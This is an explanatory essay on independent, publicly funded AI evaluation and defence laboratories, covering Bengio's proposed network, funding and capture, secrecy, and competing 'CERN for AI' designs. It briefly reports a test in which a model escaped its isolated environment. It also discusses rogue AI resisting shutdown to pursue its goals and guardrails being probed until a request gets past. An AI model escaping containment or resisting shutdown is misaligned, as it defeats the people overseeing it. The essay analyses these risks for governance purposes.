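# Independent non-profit, publicly funded laboratories for evaluating AI harms and building defences

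## What is an independent, publicly funded AI laboratory?

An independent, publicly funded AI laboratory is a research organisation, funded largely by taxpayers, that studies the harms advanced artificial intelligence could cause or builds defences against them. It reaches its own conclusions, free from control by AI companies and by the governments that fund it. Few organisations meet this definition today. Much of the testing of powerful AI systems happens inside AI companies, and the rest in government institutes, universities and small non-profits funded by donations. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), an essay by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern machine learning, makes the best-known case for such laboratories and calls for a network of them. LawZero (2026), the non-profit Bengio founded, has since announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from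 Canada and Germany.

### Developers, evaluations and defences

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a frontier developer, but a bank that uses ChatGPT to answer customers' questions on its website is not, because the bank hasn't changed what the model can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier models as those no more than a year behind the best available, and counts a company as a developer if it trains such a model from scratch or greatly extends someone else's. Under this definition, a company that stopped improving its models would soon no longer count as a frontier developer, even though its models would be as capable and dangerous as before.

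An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves and what harm it could cause. In the most familiar kind, a tester sends a chatbot many requests for hateful text or illicit advice and counts how often it complies. OpenAI ran such tests on GPT-5, which it released in 2025. Testers may also give a model multiple-choice questions, or a computer and a long job to finish. In a "human uplift" study, researchers compare how well people carry out a task with an AI's help and with, for instance, only an internet search.

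Evaluating an AI model takes judgement at every stage. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, describes the steps for one common kind of test, in which software does the marking. The evaluator first decides why the test is needed and exactly which ability it should measure. They then choose tasks that fairly represent that ability, the wording of the questions, the number of attempts and the marking scheme. Next, they try to draw out the model's real level of skill, which practitioners call capability elicitation, because a model that refuses a question or misreads its format will look weaker than it is. After the run, someone reads transcripts to find failures that an average score hides. A tester who wanted a reassuring answer about,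 say, a model's skill at cyberattacks could get one without falsifying anything, by wording the questions poorly and stopping early.

A defensive system is a tool, possibly itself an AI, that detects, blocks or limits harm from AI systems or their users. One example is an email filter that catches scam messages written with a chatbot. Bengio is concerned with larger dangers, such as armies of automated "trolls" that study a person's online history to learn how to sway them, or cyberattacks with millions of coordinated viruses. Bengio argues that if people face an enemy smarter than they are, they will want help that is smarter than they are too. Such help could include a guardrail, a system that checks another AI's proposed output or action and can block it. LawZero (2025) expects new guardrails to come from its planned Scientist AI, which would estimate what is true or likely and have no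 goals of its own.

### The trouble with testing one's own product

Developers already evaluate their own models. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, an internal team usually measures a model's dangerous capabilities first and then assesses the precautions against them, and outsiders may complement that work. Internal evaluation has advantages because the company's staff know how they built the model, can look inside it and can start testing long before anyone else has seen it.

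The company that profits from a release also decides whether it is safe. Brundage and colleagues describe how this basic conflict of interest puts pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead on time. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* records a keynote in which Rumman Chowdhury, then head of Humane Intelligence, said that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Testing can go wrong even when everyone acts in good faith, because testers make dozens of small choices, and a team whose colleagues are waiting to launch has a reason to make them leniently.

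Brundage and colleagues give examples of this conflict of interest from other industries. They attribute the Boeing 737 MAX disasters to excessive self-certification and to commercial pressure that overrode safety concerns. Hiring an outsider does not remove the conflict if the outsider depends on the company's fees. Their examples of this are Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed in scandal although professional auditors had examined their accounts. These analogies show that the conflict can do great damage, but not how often an AI company has slanted a result.

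The problem for outsiders is that they know much less about the product. In a survey of practice at the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. That hampers even simple tests. For example, a model may score higher on a test if its training data contained the questions, and outsiders, unlike the developer, usually don't know what was in that data. A provider may also serve a weaker version of the model than the one it advertises, because of a faulty setting or a change meant to save computing. To catch this, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare their results with the developer's reported scores or with other published evaluations. This is sensible advice, but it can mean relying on the figures the evaluator set out to check.

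So the people who know the most about AI systems have worse incentives than those who know less. An outside laboratory is an attempt to combine good incentives with enough knowledge.

### Form, money, task and access

Several kinds of organisation try to be that outsider. Their legal form, their funding, their work and their source of models to study are easy to confuse with one another.

Legal form is the simplest part of the definition. Unlike a company, which has owners who expect a return, a non-profit has no owners. It may charge fees and run a surplus, but it must put the surplus back into its stated purpose. A government department answers to a minister. A treaty body is created by agreement between several states, and one state cannot ordinarily change its rules alone.

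A laboratory's non-profit status doesn't tell us where its money comes from. LawZero received a grant from the Gates Foundation in 2025 and then a donation of computing from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which LawZero (2026) announced in July, two months before the Canadian and German commitment. METR, a non-profit evaluator funded mainly by philanthropy, lists the British government's AI Security Institute among its supporters and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. Labels such as "publicly funded" or "philanthropic" therefore describe the source of most of a laboratory's budget, and sometimes that budget has only been promised.

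A laboratory's task may be evaluation, defence or both. Evaluation produces findings, while defensive work produces tools that somebody has to run. According to its *About* page, the AI Security Institute does both, testing models before their release, researching remedies and paying others to look for them.

People most often forget the last feature, access to models. Black-box access lets a researcher send a model questions and read the answers. White-box access lets the researcher inspect the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and internal workings. For the leading closed models, the developer decides who gets either kind of access. A laboratory can avoid needing a developer's permission only by working on models whose weights anyone may download or by training its own.

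| Type | Example | Legal form | Main source of money | Task | Source of model access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own safety team | OpenAI's | Part of a company | The company | Both | In-house |
| Philanthropically funded evaluator | METR | Non-profit | Donations | Evaluation | Developers |
| Government institute | AI Security Institute | Part of a UK ministry | UK government, £66 million a year | Both | Developers |
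| Publicly funded non-profit | LawZero | Non-profit | Canada and Germany, up to C$300 million, plus gifts | Mainly defence | Builds its own |
| Treaty laboratory | CERN | Treaty body | Member states | Particle physics | Not applicable |

The table includes CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded by treaty in the 1950s, because AI has no laboratory of that type. Several have been proposed, and Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, cites a catalogue of fourteen proposals for a "CERN for AI".

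### Independence and capture

An independent laboratory is free to choose its own questions, reach its own findings and publish them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) adds that, in practice, an evaluator must also be able to run and repeat its tests, and to keep operating from one generation of models to the next.

They have in mind cases like Kenya's. In a 2025 joint exercise, several governments' institutes tested AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Kenyan researchers created new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test data into Kiswahili, and were credited as co-authors of the final report. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model. It is unclear whether the Kenyans could have repeated the work by themselves.

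Adan and colleagues use such cases to distinguish control over a test's design from control over the computing, data, money and model access needed to run it. In the twelve African evaluation projects they examined, teams that controlled the design but not the resources achieved partial independence at most. I would not rely heavily on a sample of twelve.

The tally covers only twelve projects, and its result follows partly from the definition, which already requires an evaluator to be able to repeat its tests and continue its work. The distinction is more useful than the tally, particularly where Adan and colleagues apply it to gifts. They treat a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own while it lasts, but free computing credits as only partly the evaluator's own, because the provider can withdraw them.

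A laboratory can also be independent of one party but dependent on another. LawZero trains its own models, so no frontier developer can stop its work by closing an account. However, it now looks to two governments for a very large sum, and later governments may lose interest. METR is funded mainly by donations, takes no money from AI companies and answers to no minister, but it depends on developers for access to the models it studies, including a good deal of free usage. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. METR said that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

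A government institute can depend on both the government and AI companies. Britain's gets its budget from a ministry and early access to new models from the companies that make them. The American institute shows how much dependence on government can matter. In June 2025, the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a change that Wallsten describes, in strong terms, as a switch of mission from safety to deregulation.

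Capture is the process by which a body comes to serve its funders or those it studies instead of its stated mission. Dependence makes capture possible but not certain, and capture seldom requires an order from above. Adan and colleagues borrow the researcher Meredith Whittaker's idea of "structural capture", in which people who need a company's computers or models feel pressure to avoid findings that might put their future access at risk, even if nobody censors them. This pressure is hard to detect from outside because there is no record of the studies people were afraid to propose.

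Publication is the usual remedy for doubts about whom a laboratory serves, since outsiders can at least inspect its work. This works better for evaluation than for defence. Bengio wants laboratories to be free of both commercial and national interests, but he also wants them to keep many of their defensive methods secret so that attackers cannot design around them. Such a laboratory must be free to withhold its work as well as publish it, which leaves the public with much less evidence of whom it serves.

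## Why did Yoshua Bengio call for a network of such laboratories?

Bengio worked out his proposal in the summer of 2023. In March, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, he had signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing more powerful systems. In May he joined Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of machine learning, and the heads of AI companies in signing a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July, in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023), he asked a US Senate subcommittee for regulation, open research on AI safety, and research on countermeasures against rogue AIs. He uses "rogue AI" to mean a powerful AI that pursues harmful goals, whether or not a human intended them.

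The laboratories are part of the third request. *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, published that September, argues that regulation will fail somewhere and that a rogue AI that escapes it could be too clever for human defenders. The paper concludes that defenders will need AI that is safe and at least as capable as the rogue AI. Because whoever controls such an AI will hold dangerous power, it argues that the work should go to several non-profit laboratories in several democracies. Bengio's short summary, *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, presents this as a "plan B" in case regulation falls short.

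### Rules that leak

Bengio expects regulation to fail, partly because some countries will have weak rules or none. Competing companies and armies may skimp on safety, criminals will ignore the rules, and others will break them through carelessness. Regulators also don't yet know how best to measure or reduce the gravest risks, so their rules may be wrong or late. This is the best-supported step in the argument, because these failures are familiar from other industries. Openly released models are even harder to regulate, because regulators can't recall the copies. In April, Fortune (2026) reported Bengio's warning that anyone can download such a model and remove its maker's filters.

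Gaps in the rules matter more because they could let through something as dangerous as a rogue AI. Bengio thinks someone could build one on purpose, or one could arise by accident because people can never spell out everything they want. He compares instructing an AI to writing a contract, which a clever contractor can follow to the letter while still cheating the client. Bengio (2024), in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, adds that an AI with almost any long-term goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't reach the goal once it is off.

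In 2023 the accidental route was largely a theoretical worry, but there is now evidence for part of it. Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 66* (2026) reports that in one test Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview escaped from the isolated system meant to keep it off the wider internet. This shows that a model can get around its controls, but not that Claude Mythos Preview had any goal of surviving.

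Some leading researchers reject the premise about risk. Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and was working for Meta in 2023, publicly disagreed with both of that year's statements. In his testimony, Bengio counts LeCun among those who expected human-level AI within a few years to a couple of decades, so the two seem to have disagreed more about the danger than about the timing. Bengio replies that so much disagreement among experts about something this serious is a reason to study the risk. In a later blog post, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm from AI at 5%. He grants that such figures are expert intuition and can't settle policy alone.

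This reply is a good argument for research, since someone who puts the chance at 1% can still favour spending public money to find out more. It is a weaker argument for building very powerful AI as a defence, because experts also disagree about the dangers of doing that.

### Fighting AI with AI

Evidence from computer security most clearly supports Bengio's claim that people will need powerful AI to defend against powerful AI. According to Aventine, Anthropic's model Mythos found thousands of flaws in popular software, including every major operating system and browser, and some had reportedly existed for decades. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and let about 40 companies, including Apple and Microsoft, use it to secure their systems. This is close to the kind of defence Bengio had in mind, except that a single company decided who could use it.

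Dangers other than hacking may call for different defences. Bengio's testimony lists four things governments can act on: who has access to powerful AI, whether it behaves as intended, how intelligent it is, and how much it can do in the world. Some of his suggestions address the last of these without needing superhuman AI. For example, he would have governments monitor how biotechnology companies create new organisms and tie social media accounts to people who have registered in person. The argument that a smarter attacker calls for a smarter defender is therefore fairly strong for hacking but much weaker for a new virus.

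Building more capable defensive AI could also increase the danger. Bengio accepts that defensive AIs might themselves turn rogue, and that nobody knows how to build an AI that is guaranteed to be safe. In 2023 he proposed researching safety at the same time and keeping any advance in capability secret. Even research on guardrails advances capabilities. A guardrail has to predict whether an action will cause harm, and by October 2024 Bengio acknowledged that better prediction requires more capable AI, which would increase every risk he lists if the laboratories shared it globally.

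The case for the laboratories depends on whether they would remove more risk than they add, and nobody has measured either amount. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe from rogue AI is 5% and the laboratories would prevent a fifth of such catastrophes. They would then reduce the risk by one percentage point. If their own work added more than one point, through an accident, a theft or a faster race, they would leave the world worse off. Bengio wrote in 2023 that even "the tiniest probability of a major catastrophe" is unacceptable, but that principle also applies to any risk the laboratories create.

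The best reply is that companies are racing ahead anyway, so a few careful non-profits would add little to the pace and might add a great deal to defence, which has far less money behind it. Bengio's later work also aims to build defensive AIs with no goals of their own, such as LawZero's planned Scientist AI, which should be less likely to go rogue. But people could still use them in dangerous ways. A reader called MichaelDickens commented on 80,000 Hours' (2026) interview with Bengio, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, that many people would ask such an AI how to build a superintelligence, and that others would then rush to build one first. Bengio makes much the same point in the interview, saying that technical safety is not enough without international agreements.

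### Why several laboratories?

An AI that can stop millions of coordinated computer viruses could probably launch them too. Bengio doesn't trust any single owner with that much power. A company would use it to win markets, and a government might use it against other countries or its own opponents. He points out that safety rules can make the problem worse, because if only a few licensed laboratories may handle the most dangerous systems, the people who run them become very powerful.

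There is good evidence that control of AI is already concentrated. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. How much a superhuman AI would add to this concentration of power is a matter of judgement.

Bengio called for a network of laboratories to avoid a "single point of failure", a part whose breakdown brings down the whole system. He worries that democracy might collapse in the one country that holds the best AI, that the one leading laboratory might create a rogue AI by accident or on purpose, or that a laboratory might make a vital discovery and keep it from the others. If several laboratories had AIs of similar strength, he argues, the rest could hold a failed one in check.

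Spreading the work across more laboratories is meant to make an accident less deadly, but it also makes one more likely. If each laboratory has a 1% chance of producing a rogue AI, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five does so is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. The added risk is worth taking only if the remaining AIs can contain the rogue one.

Bengio himself gave a strong reason to doubt that the laboratories could contain a rogue AI. In arguing against the open release of powerful models, he said that good AIs would not necessarily beat a smaller number of bad ones, because the outcome depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage. He was responding to some defenders of open models, who argue that the good AIs would win by outnumbering the bad ones if everyone had a powerful AI. A rogue AI could choose the weapon that most favours the attacker, such as a disease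 that it develops in secret and releases all at once, before the defenders have a cure. The same problem applies to his proposed network. A few well-run laboratories would coordinate better than millions of strangers, but they would still need time to find the cure. Bengio's answer is that no single tool will be enough, so society should build many partial defences. This is a fair reason to include the laboratories among those defences, but it gives less support for relying on them to contain a rogue AI.

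The laboratories might also race one another. Bengio hopes for "coopetition", in which they compete a little but share their progress, as academic groups do. Sharing reduces the incentive to get ahead, but it also lets a thief steal everyone's work by breaking into the least secure laboratory, and AIs built with the same methods may have the same flaws. In his testimony, Bengio praises a network for its "independent and diverse research directions", but the balance of power he wants depends on every laboratory having roughly what the others have. He doesn't say how much independence and diversity he would give up for that balance.

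### Rules for the network

Most of Bengio's design rules follow from his distrust of owners. He wants the laboratories to be non-profit because investors seek higher revenue and market share, and would want to keep discoveries from competitors. Investors would also dislike some of the safest designs, such as AI that can't act by itself, which has far fewer commercial uses than AI that can. Bengio admits that a company could probably raise money faster.

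He therefore wants governments to pay most of the cost, since the work needs expensive computing and well-paid staff. But governments may want something in return, such as a military advantage or a tool against domestic opponents. He proposes that several democracies negotiate the funding together and agree to rule out such aims, so that the laboratories are independent of any one government. If the American, German and Canadian governments all had to agree before a laboratory changed its purpose, none of them could redirect it alone.

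The laboratories would have a single mission, to defend humanity safely against rogue AIs, and their rules would forbid using AI to seek military or economic dominance. Bengio wants this ban because he thinks a laboratory seeking dominance would provoke others to race it, and safety would then come second. He also testified that outsiders could audit the laboratories against safety rules set by the international community and the participating governments. The laboratories would pass useful by-products, in medicine for example, to universities and companies to develop.

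An umbrella organisation would coordinate the laboratories, set their safety standards and might pool computing power and some of the funding. It would also work with a body representing all countries, including non-democratic ones, since some safety methods would be worth using everywhere. Bengio suggests a link with the United Nations to keep power from concentrating in a few rich countries at the expense of poorer ones.

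All of this depends on enforcement, and Bengio leaves most of that open. He doesn't say who would appoint the directors, how member states would vote, or what would happen to a state that broke the ban on dominance. Enforcement would be harder because he also wants the laboratories to work closely with national security agencies. Bengio (2023), in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, explained why they must to a working group of the committee that advises the US president on AI. He said the agencies would help the laboratories understand threats and vulnerabilities and would help put the defences to use. These are good reasons, but the laboratories' closest partners would then be the parts of government most interested in military advantage.

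### The dispute over secrecy

Bengio told the advisory committee that the laboratories would run much like academic ones, except that they would do classified research and share it only within the network. Secrecy would keep attackers from designing around the defences. Bengio also wants it to keep defenders ahead of a rogue AI, which would probably draw on the best published research, so defenders would need to know something unpublished. This second reason is weaker, because a rogue AI that emerged inside a frontier developer could also draw on the company's unpublished work.

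Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Cryptographers publish their ciphers and assume that attackers know the design, because outsiders often spot weaknesses that the designers missed. A secret defence that only a few colleagues have examined may fail the first time a real attacker tries to break it.

A good cipher stays safe after publication because its security rests on a secret key, which the user can change. A guardrail has no such key, and someone with a copy can keep trying requests until one gets past it. Bengio similarly argues that attackers find weaknesses more easily in open models, and that the maker can't repair copies others have already downloaded. He would also keep much of the research public. In *Government Interventions to Avert Future Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio (2024) again asks for public research on safety alongside classified research on AI that protects people.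 Laboratories within the network could check one another's work.

Public accountability is harder to preserve. Governments usually decide what to classify and who may read it, so the rule would give them a good deal of control over laboratories meant to be independent of them. Auditors with clearance could inspect the laboratories, but voters would have to trust what the auditors told them. CERN's founding treaty, by contrast, requires it to publish its results.

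By 2024 Bengio suggested that countries could safely share ways to evaluate risks and build guardrails, but that sharing advances in capability would be dangerous. This distinction is more useful than his earlier one because it leaves much more for outsiders to check. It would be difficult to apply, since he says in the same passage that better guardrails need advances in capability.

### A club of democracies

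Bengio restricts the first members to democracies partly because he thinks they make safer decisions. He compares a dictator to a machine-learning system that settles on one reading of the evidence, and a democracy to one that weighs every plausible reading. The analogy explains his view but isn't evidence for it. His argument for having several members is stronger, since any one country, including a democracy, may turn authoritarian.

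China is the obvious country missing from the proposed network. In his statement to the advisory committee, Bengio suggested "maybe Five Eyes" as members, meaning the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Classified laboratories in those countries, working with their security agencies on AI more capable than anything published, would look a lot like a weapons programme to the Chinese government, which might well respond by speeding up its own.

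Bengio has a better answer to this than the membership list suggests. In the same statement, he said that the "immediate and primary action" should be talks with China on shared principles, including a commitment not to use powerful AI in military attacks. He has since argued that both sides have an interest in preventing each other's accidents, because a rogue AI would not be confined by borders. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes a meeting in Venice of Western and Chinese AI scientists, including Bengio, so there has been some contact of this kind.

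A ban on seeking military dominance would reassure China only if China could verify compliance, and Bengio wrote in 2024 that no reliable way of verifying an AI treaty existed. He wants governments to fund research on verification, including controls built into chips. Until such verification works, the network might protect its members from rogue AIs while making relations with China worse.

### From defence to building

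Bengio first proposed the network as a backup in case regulation failed, but later versions of the proposal gave the laboratories a role beyond defence. By October 2024 he was asking what kind of organisation should develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across a broad range of mental skills. He thought that non-profit laboratories in several countries, funded by governments but at arm's length from them, could play a critical part.

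The stated motive also broadened. Abecassis and colleagues, a group of 29 that includes Bengio, argue that middle-sized economies should pool their computing, data and researchers to build competitive frontier models. They warn that countries that rely on American or Chinese AI could be cut off or face poor terms, while countries that avoid it will fall behind. They also see unmet demand for reliable AI. A coalition that sells AI to keep up with the United States and China would need a looser rule on commercial aims than the one Bengio set in 2023.

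In the December essay *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) divides the catastrophic risks of AI into destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs. He argues that societies will flourish only if they manage AI as a global public good. The essay gives concentrated power and rogue AI equal weight, whereas in 2023 he treated rogue AI as the main threat and concentrated power mainly as something to avoid while countering it.

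Bengio went further in the interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that a dictatorship built with AI was probably more likely than loss of control. He gave this ranking because he now sees a technical way to prevent unintended loss of control, so it depends heavily on his confidence in his own research. It also makes governance more important to his case, because an AI that never goes rogue would still obey a dictator. In January he told Fortune (2026) that LawZero's board would help decide how to share the lab's work and how to keep it from becoming "a tool of domination".

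The larger ambition has drawn criticism that the 2023 proposal partly avoided. Anton Leicht, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that middle powers are too far behind to catch up and would do better to align with a superpower while keeping something that the superpower needs. Aventine also quotes Leicht as doubting that many countries could put large sums into one project without fighting over who controls it. Bengio acknowledged the difficulty but said countries should at least try, if only "to flex the muscle of joint governance". The computing figures support his critics, at least on catching up, since the European Union's share of the world total fell from 12% at the start of 2023 to under 5% by April 2026.

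Leicht's point about control also applies to the original network, because its protection against capture depends on several governments agreeing and continuing to agree. So far only Canada and Germany have committed money to anything similar. Like the 2023 proposal, their commitment to LawZero provides public funding for a non-profit, but it funds only one laboratory, with no others to act as a check on it.

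## What other designs have been proposed?

Most alternatives to Bengio's network are called "CERN for AI". The name helps win support for the idea, since CERN is a famous case of countries sharing expensive equipment, but people use it for very different institutions. Kevin Kohler of the Simon Institute, a think tank, sorted the fourteen proposals in his 2025 catalogue into four clusters. A comment under the online essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, written with the help of the AI model Claude, describes them as a public counterweight to commercial laboratories, an international institute that tests models for safety, a scheme to keep Europe competitive in computing, and a joint project to build frontier models.

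The European research network CLAIRE has asked for a public counterweight since 2018. Its *CERN for AI* calls for publicly owned and operated AI infrastructure, with research that stops short of finished products. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion article in Science|Business, sets stricter conditions, including a founding treaty, only public funding, and independence from both industry and the European Commission.

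An international testing institute would have a narrower task but less control over its own work. CERN owns its accelerator, so its physicists don't need a company's permission to use it. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, points out that a similar body for frontier AI safety would need privileged access to companies' models.

Several groups have designed joint projects to build frontier models, usually for countries that fear depending on American or Chinese AI. Abecassis and colleagues offer one blueprint, and Public AI (2025) describes another, modelled on Airbus, the European consortium that grew into the world's largest aerospace manufacturer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead proposes that the United States lead a partnership with allies and companies. The partners would start with a pilot, increase their investment based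 on its results, bring in the remaining projects and only then seek agreements with adversaries.

Whether any of these designs is a good idea depends on what would happen without it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* compares a multinational project with an American government project, regulated private companies and a global project led by the United Nations. A coalition of democracies building superintelligence looks alarming if the alternative is that nobody builds it, but much better if the alternative is that a single government does.

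*A CERN for AI is a distraction* rejects this whole family of designs. It argues that politicians might fund a new laboratory that tries to catch up with the companies, but that this would do little for safety. A pause in which all the companies merge their work would help, it argues, but is very unlikely. It proposes that governments first agree on red lines and then set up a body to verify them, like the International Atomic Energy Agency. It assumes that weak enforcement and a lack of political will hold safety back much more than a shortage of research does. The objection is strong against a laboratory that promises safety and spends its money on catching up, but weaker against a testing institute, because inspectors can't enforce a red line until somebody has worked out how to tell when a model has crossed it.

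### Europe's blueprint and Europe's laboratory

According to Wallsten, the most detailed of the CERN proposals comes from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank. Wallsten gives its size as €35 billion and 3,000 staff. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, or roughly €10–12 billion a year.

For that, Europe would get an institution that researches how to make general-purpose AI reliable, scales up promising methods into advanced systems, applies them to social problems and works on hardware. CFG borrows half of its structure from ARPA, the American defence research agency. ARPA hires programme directors, gives them broad freedom and has them fund outside teams, which keeps the agency flexible. That suits open research but not work on a model that is a target for theft, so CFG adds permanent in-house teams for anything that needs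 tight security or close collaboration. CFG's earlier report suggested one hub for the staff and one to five more for the computers.

Member countries would keep ultimate control through a board of representatives. Two boards of independent experts would advise them, one on whether the work still served the mission and the other on scaling up and releasing systems. The first members would be European states and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The legal form would be a Joint Undertaking, a type of research body that EU law already provides for.

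The budget would come from the EU, the member countries and private partners, with extra income from licensing technology and renting out computing power. CFG would screen the private funders rigorously. Even so, CFG wants the laboratory to improve Europe's competitiveness "from day one" as well as to make AI trustworthy, and these purposes can conflict. A finding that delayed a profitable system would help make AI trustworthy but hurt competitiveness, and the partners and licensees would all favour competitiveness.

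On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland joined the European Commission in launching a smaller laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). The French presidency's announcement, Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), describes a research laboratory that combines public computing capacity with private investment. It will be a non-profit, and Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports private commitments of €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and says work is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

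EFAI's initial funding is about 3% of what CFG thought a European laboratory would need for its first three years, although the public computing may be worth much more. If the €800 million is part of the €1 billion, companies and other private backers are probably supplying most of the money. EFAI would then not meet the requirement for exclusively public funding. Its stated aim is to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers, which is closer to industrial policy than to Bengio's defence against rogue AI.

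The Commission has taken a similar approach in a smaller scheme for scientists who use AI. According to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026), Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind are among the first to pledge contributions, which may be computing, software or access to models. Such contributions are useful to scientists who use AI, but they would create a conflict of interest for a laboratory that looks for faults in Google DeepMind's models.

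### Merging the race

Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, would include the companies. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he describes a small coalition of companies and countries that grows until it leads the world in AI. He favors merging their projects because the best security engineer and the best safety researcher each help only one project today, and perhaps not the one with the most capable model. A merged project with a large lead could also slow down when something looked unsafe, which a company with three close rivals can't easily do.

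In this plan, the members would first build chips and data centres secure enough to reach the top level of the research organisation RAND's scale for protecting model weights. Next, they would work out how to keep AI safe as it passes human ability. They would build such AI and distribute versions of it around the world only after that. The order is important because if the members pooled their knowledge of capabilities first, a thief could steal all of it at once.

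Brundage's treatment of secrecy is more careful than Bengio's. He would keep the weights secret, and perhaps divide knowledge of the algorithms among separate teams so that one defector couldn't take all of it. But he wants the organisation to be open about who can change the AI's goals, with strong protection for whistleblowers and the removal of leaders when needed. He thinks further secrecy would weaken the project's security and alarm other countries. His security tests might involve the National Security Agency, the American electronic spying agency. He sees the risk of capture by the security services but admits he can't find a way to do without them.

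He leaves much else open, including whether the project would be a government agency or a government-funded non-profit, and he says he isn't sure it is the right plan. The plan also relies heavily on one organisation, and Bengio wanted several laboratories to avoid that.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, would outlaw rivals, which in Brundage's plan only fall behind. A treaty would make MAGIC the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban everyone else from training a model with more than a set amount of computing. Cloud companies, which already track how much computing their customers use, would have to block larger runs. Later, the members would keep a register of advanced chips and restrict exports to countries that stayed out. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud,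 could continue as before.

Hausenloy and colleagues' argument for a monopoly is also an argument against relying on evaluation. They say an AI could improve so quickly during training that testing the finished model may come too late, so somebody must watch the training and be able to stop it. MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to make equally capable ones that were provably safe. It would slowly move on to stronger models if it succeeded, and otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough.

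That first step could last a very long time, because nobody knows how to prove that such a model is safe, as Bengio conceded of his own defensive AIs. In that case, MAGIC would be a worldwide ban with a research institute attached. Some readers will consider that a good outcome, but it makes the ban much more important than the laboratory, and the proposal deliberately leaves aside whether governments would agree to a ban.

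Enforcement would also get harder. As algorithms improve, a given amount of computing produces a more capable model, so the proposal would keep lowering the limit. Each reduction would bring more companies and universities under the ban. Chips are already difficult to police. Wallsten cites a $160 million smuggling network uncovered in December 2025 and at least $1 billion of restricted chips that reached China despite American export controls.

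Scientists at MAGIC would work in sealed-off teams on systems disconnected from the internet. They would face background checks, monitoring of their private lives and prison for leaking classified information. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that this centralisation could slow safety research, and they suggest fewer than ten linked laboratories as an alternative. That arrangement would somewhat resemble Bengio's network combined with a global ban.

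A third design draws on Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, where scientists in sealed suits handle viruses such as Ebola. In *A Joint International AI Lab*, published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) ask how countries might govern a shared laboratory for very advanced AI, stop sensitive information from leaking, and respond if the work revealed a threat to global security. They contrast this with an "AGI Manhattan Project", in which one country builds such an AI for itself. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues went further in an earlier paper from the same centre, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, proposing that very high-risk AI be developed and run only inside an international joint laboratory.

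AI laboratories can borrow good habits from biology, such as deciding in advance who can halt an experiment. Biology is less useful as a model for physical containment. A virus escapes through a torn glove or a faulty filter, but a thief can copy a model's weights over a network and leave the original in place. A model can also look for a way out, which a virus doesn't do, and Claude Mythos Preview found one.

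### Fourteen scholars and no models

Scott Wallsten, an economist who heads the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, proposes an AI equivalent of RAND, whose researchers developed many of the basic ideas of nuclear strategy after the Second World War. The institute would not work directly with frontier models. Wallsten thinks governments don't yet understand the problem well enough to regulate it. Even the term "AI safety" has at least four meanings, from making an AI pursue the intended goals to designing the institutions that oversee it, so ministers at a summit can agree on a text but have different ideas of what it is about.

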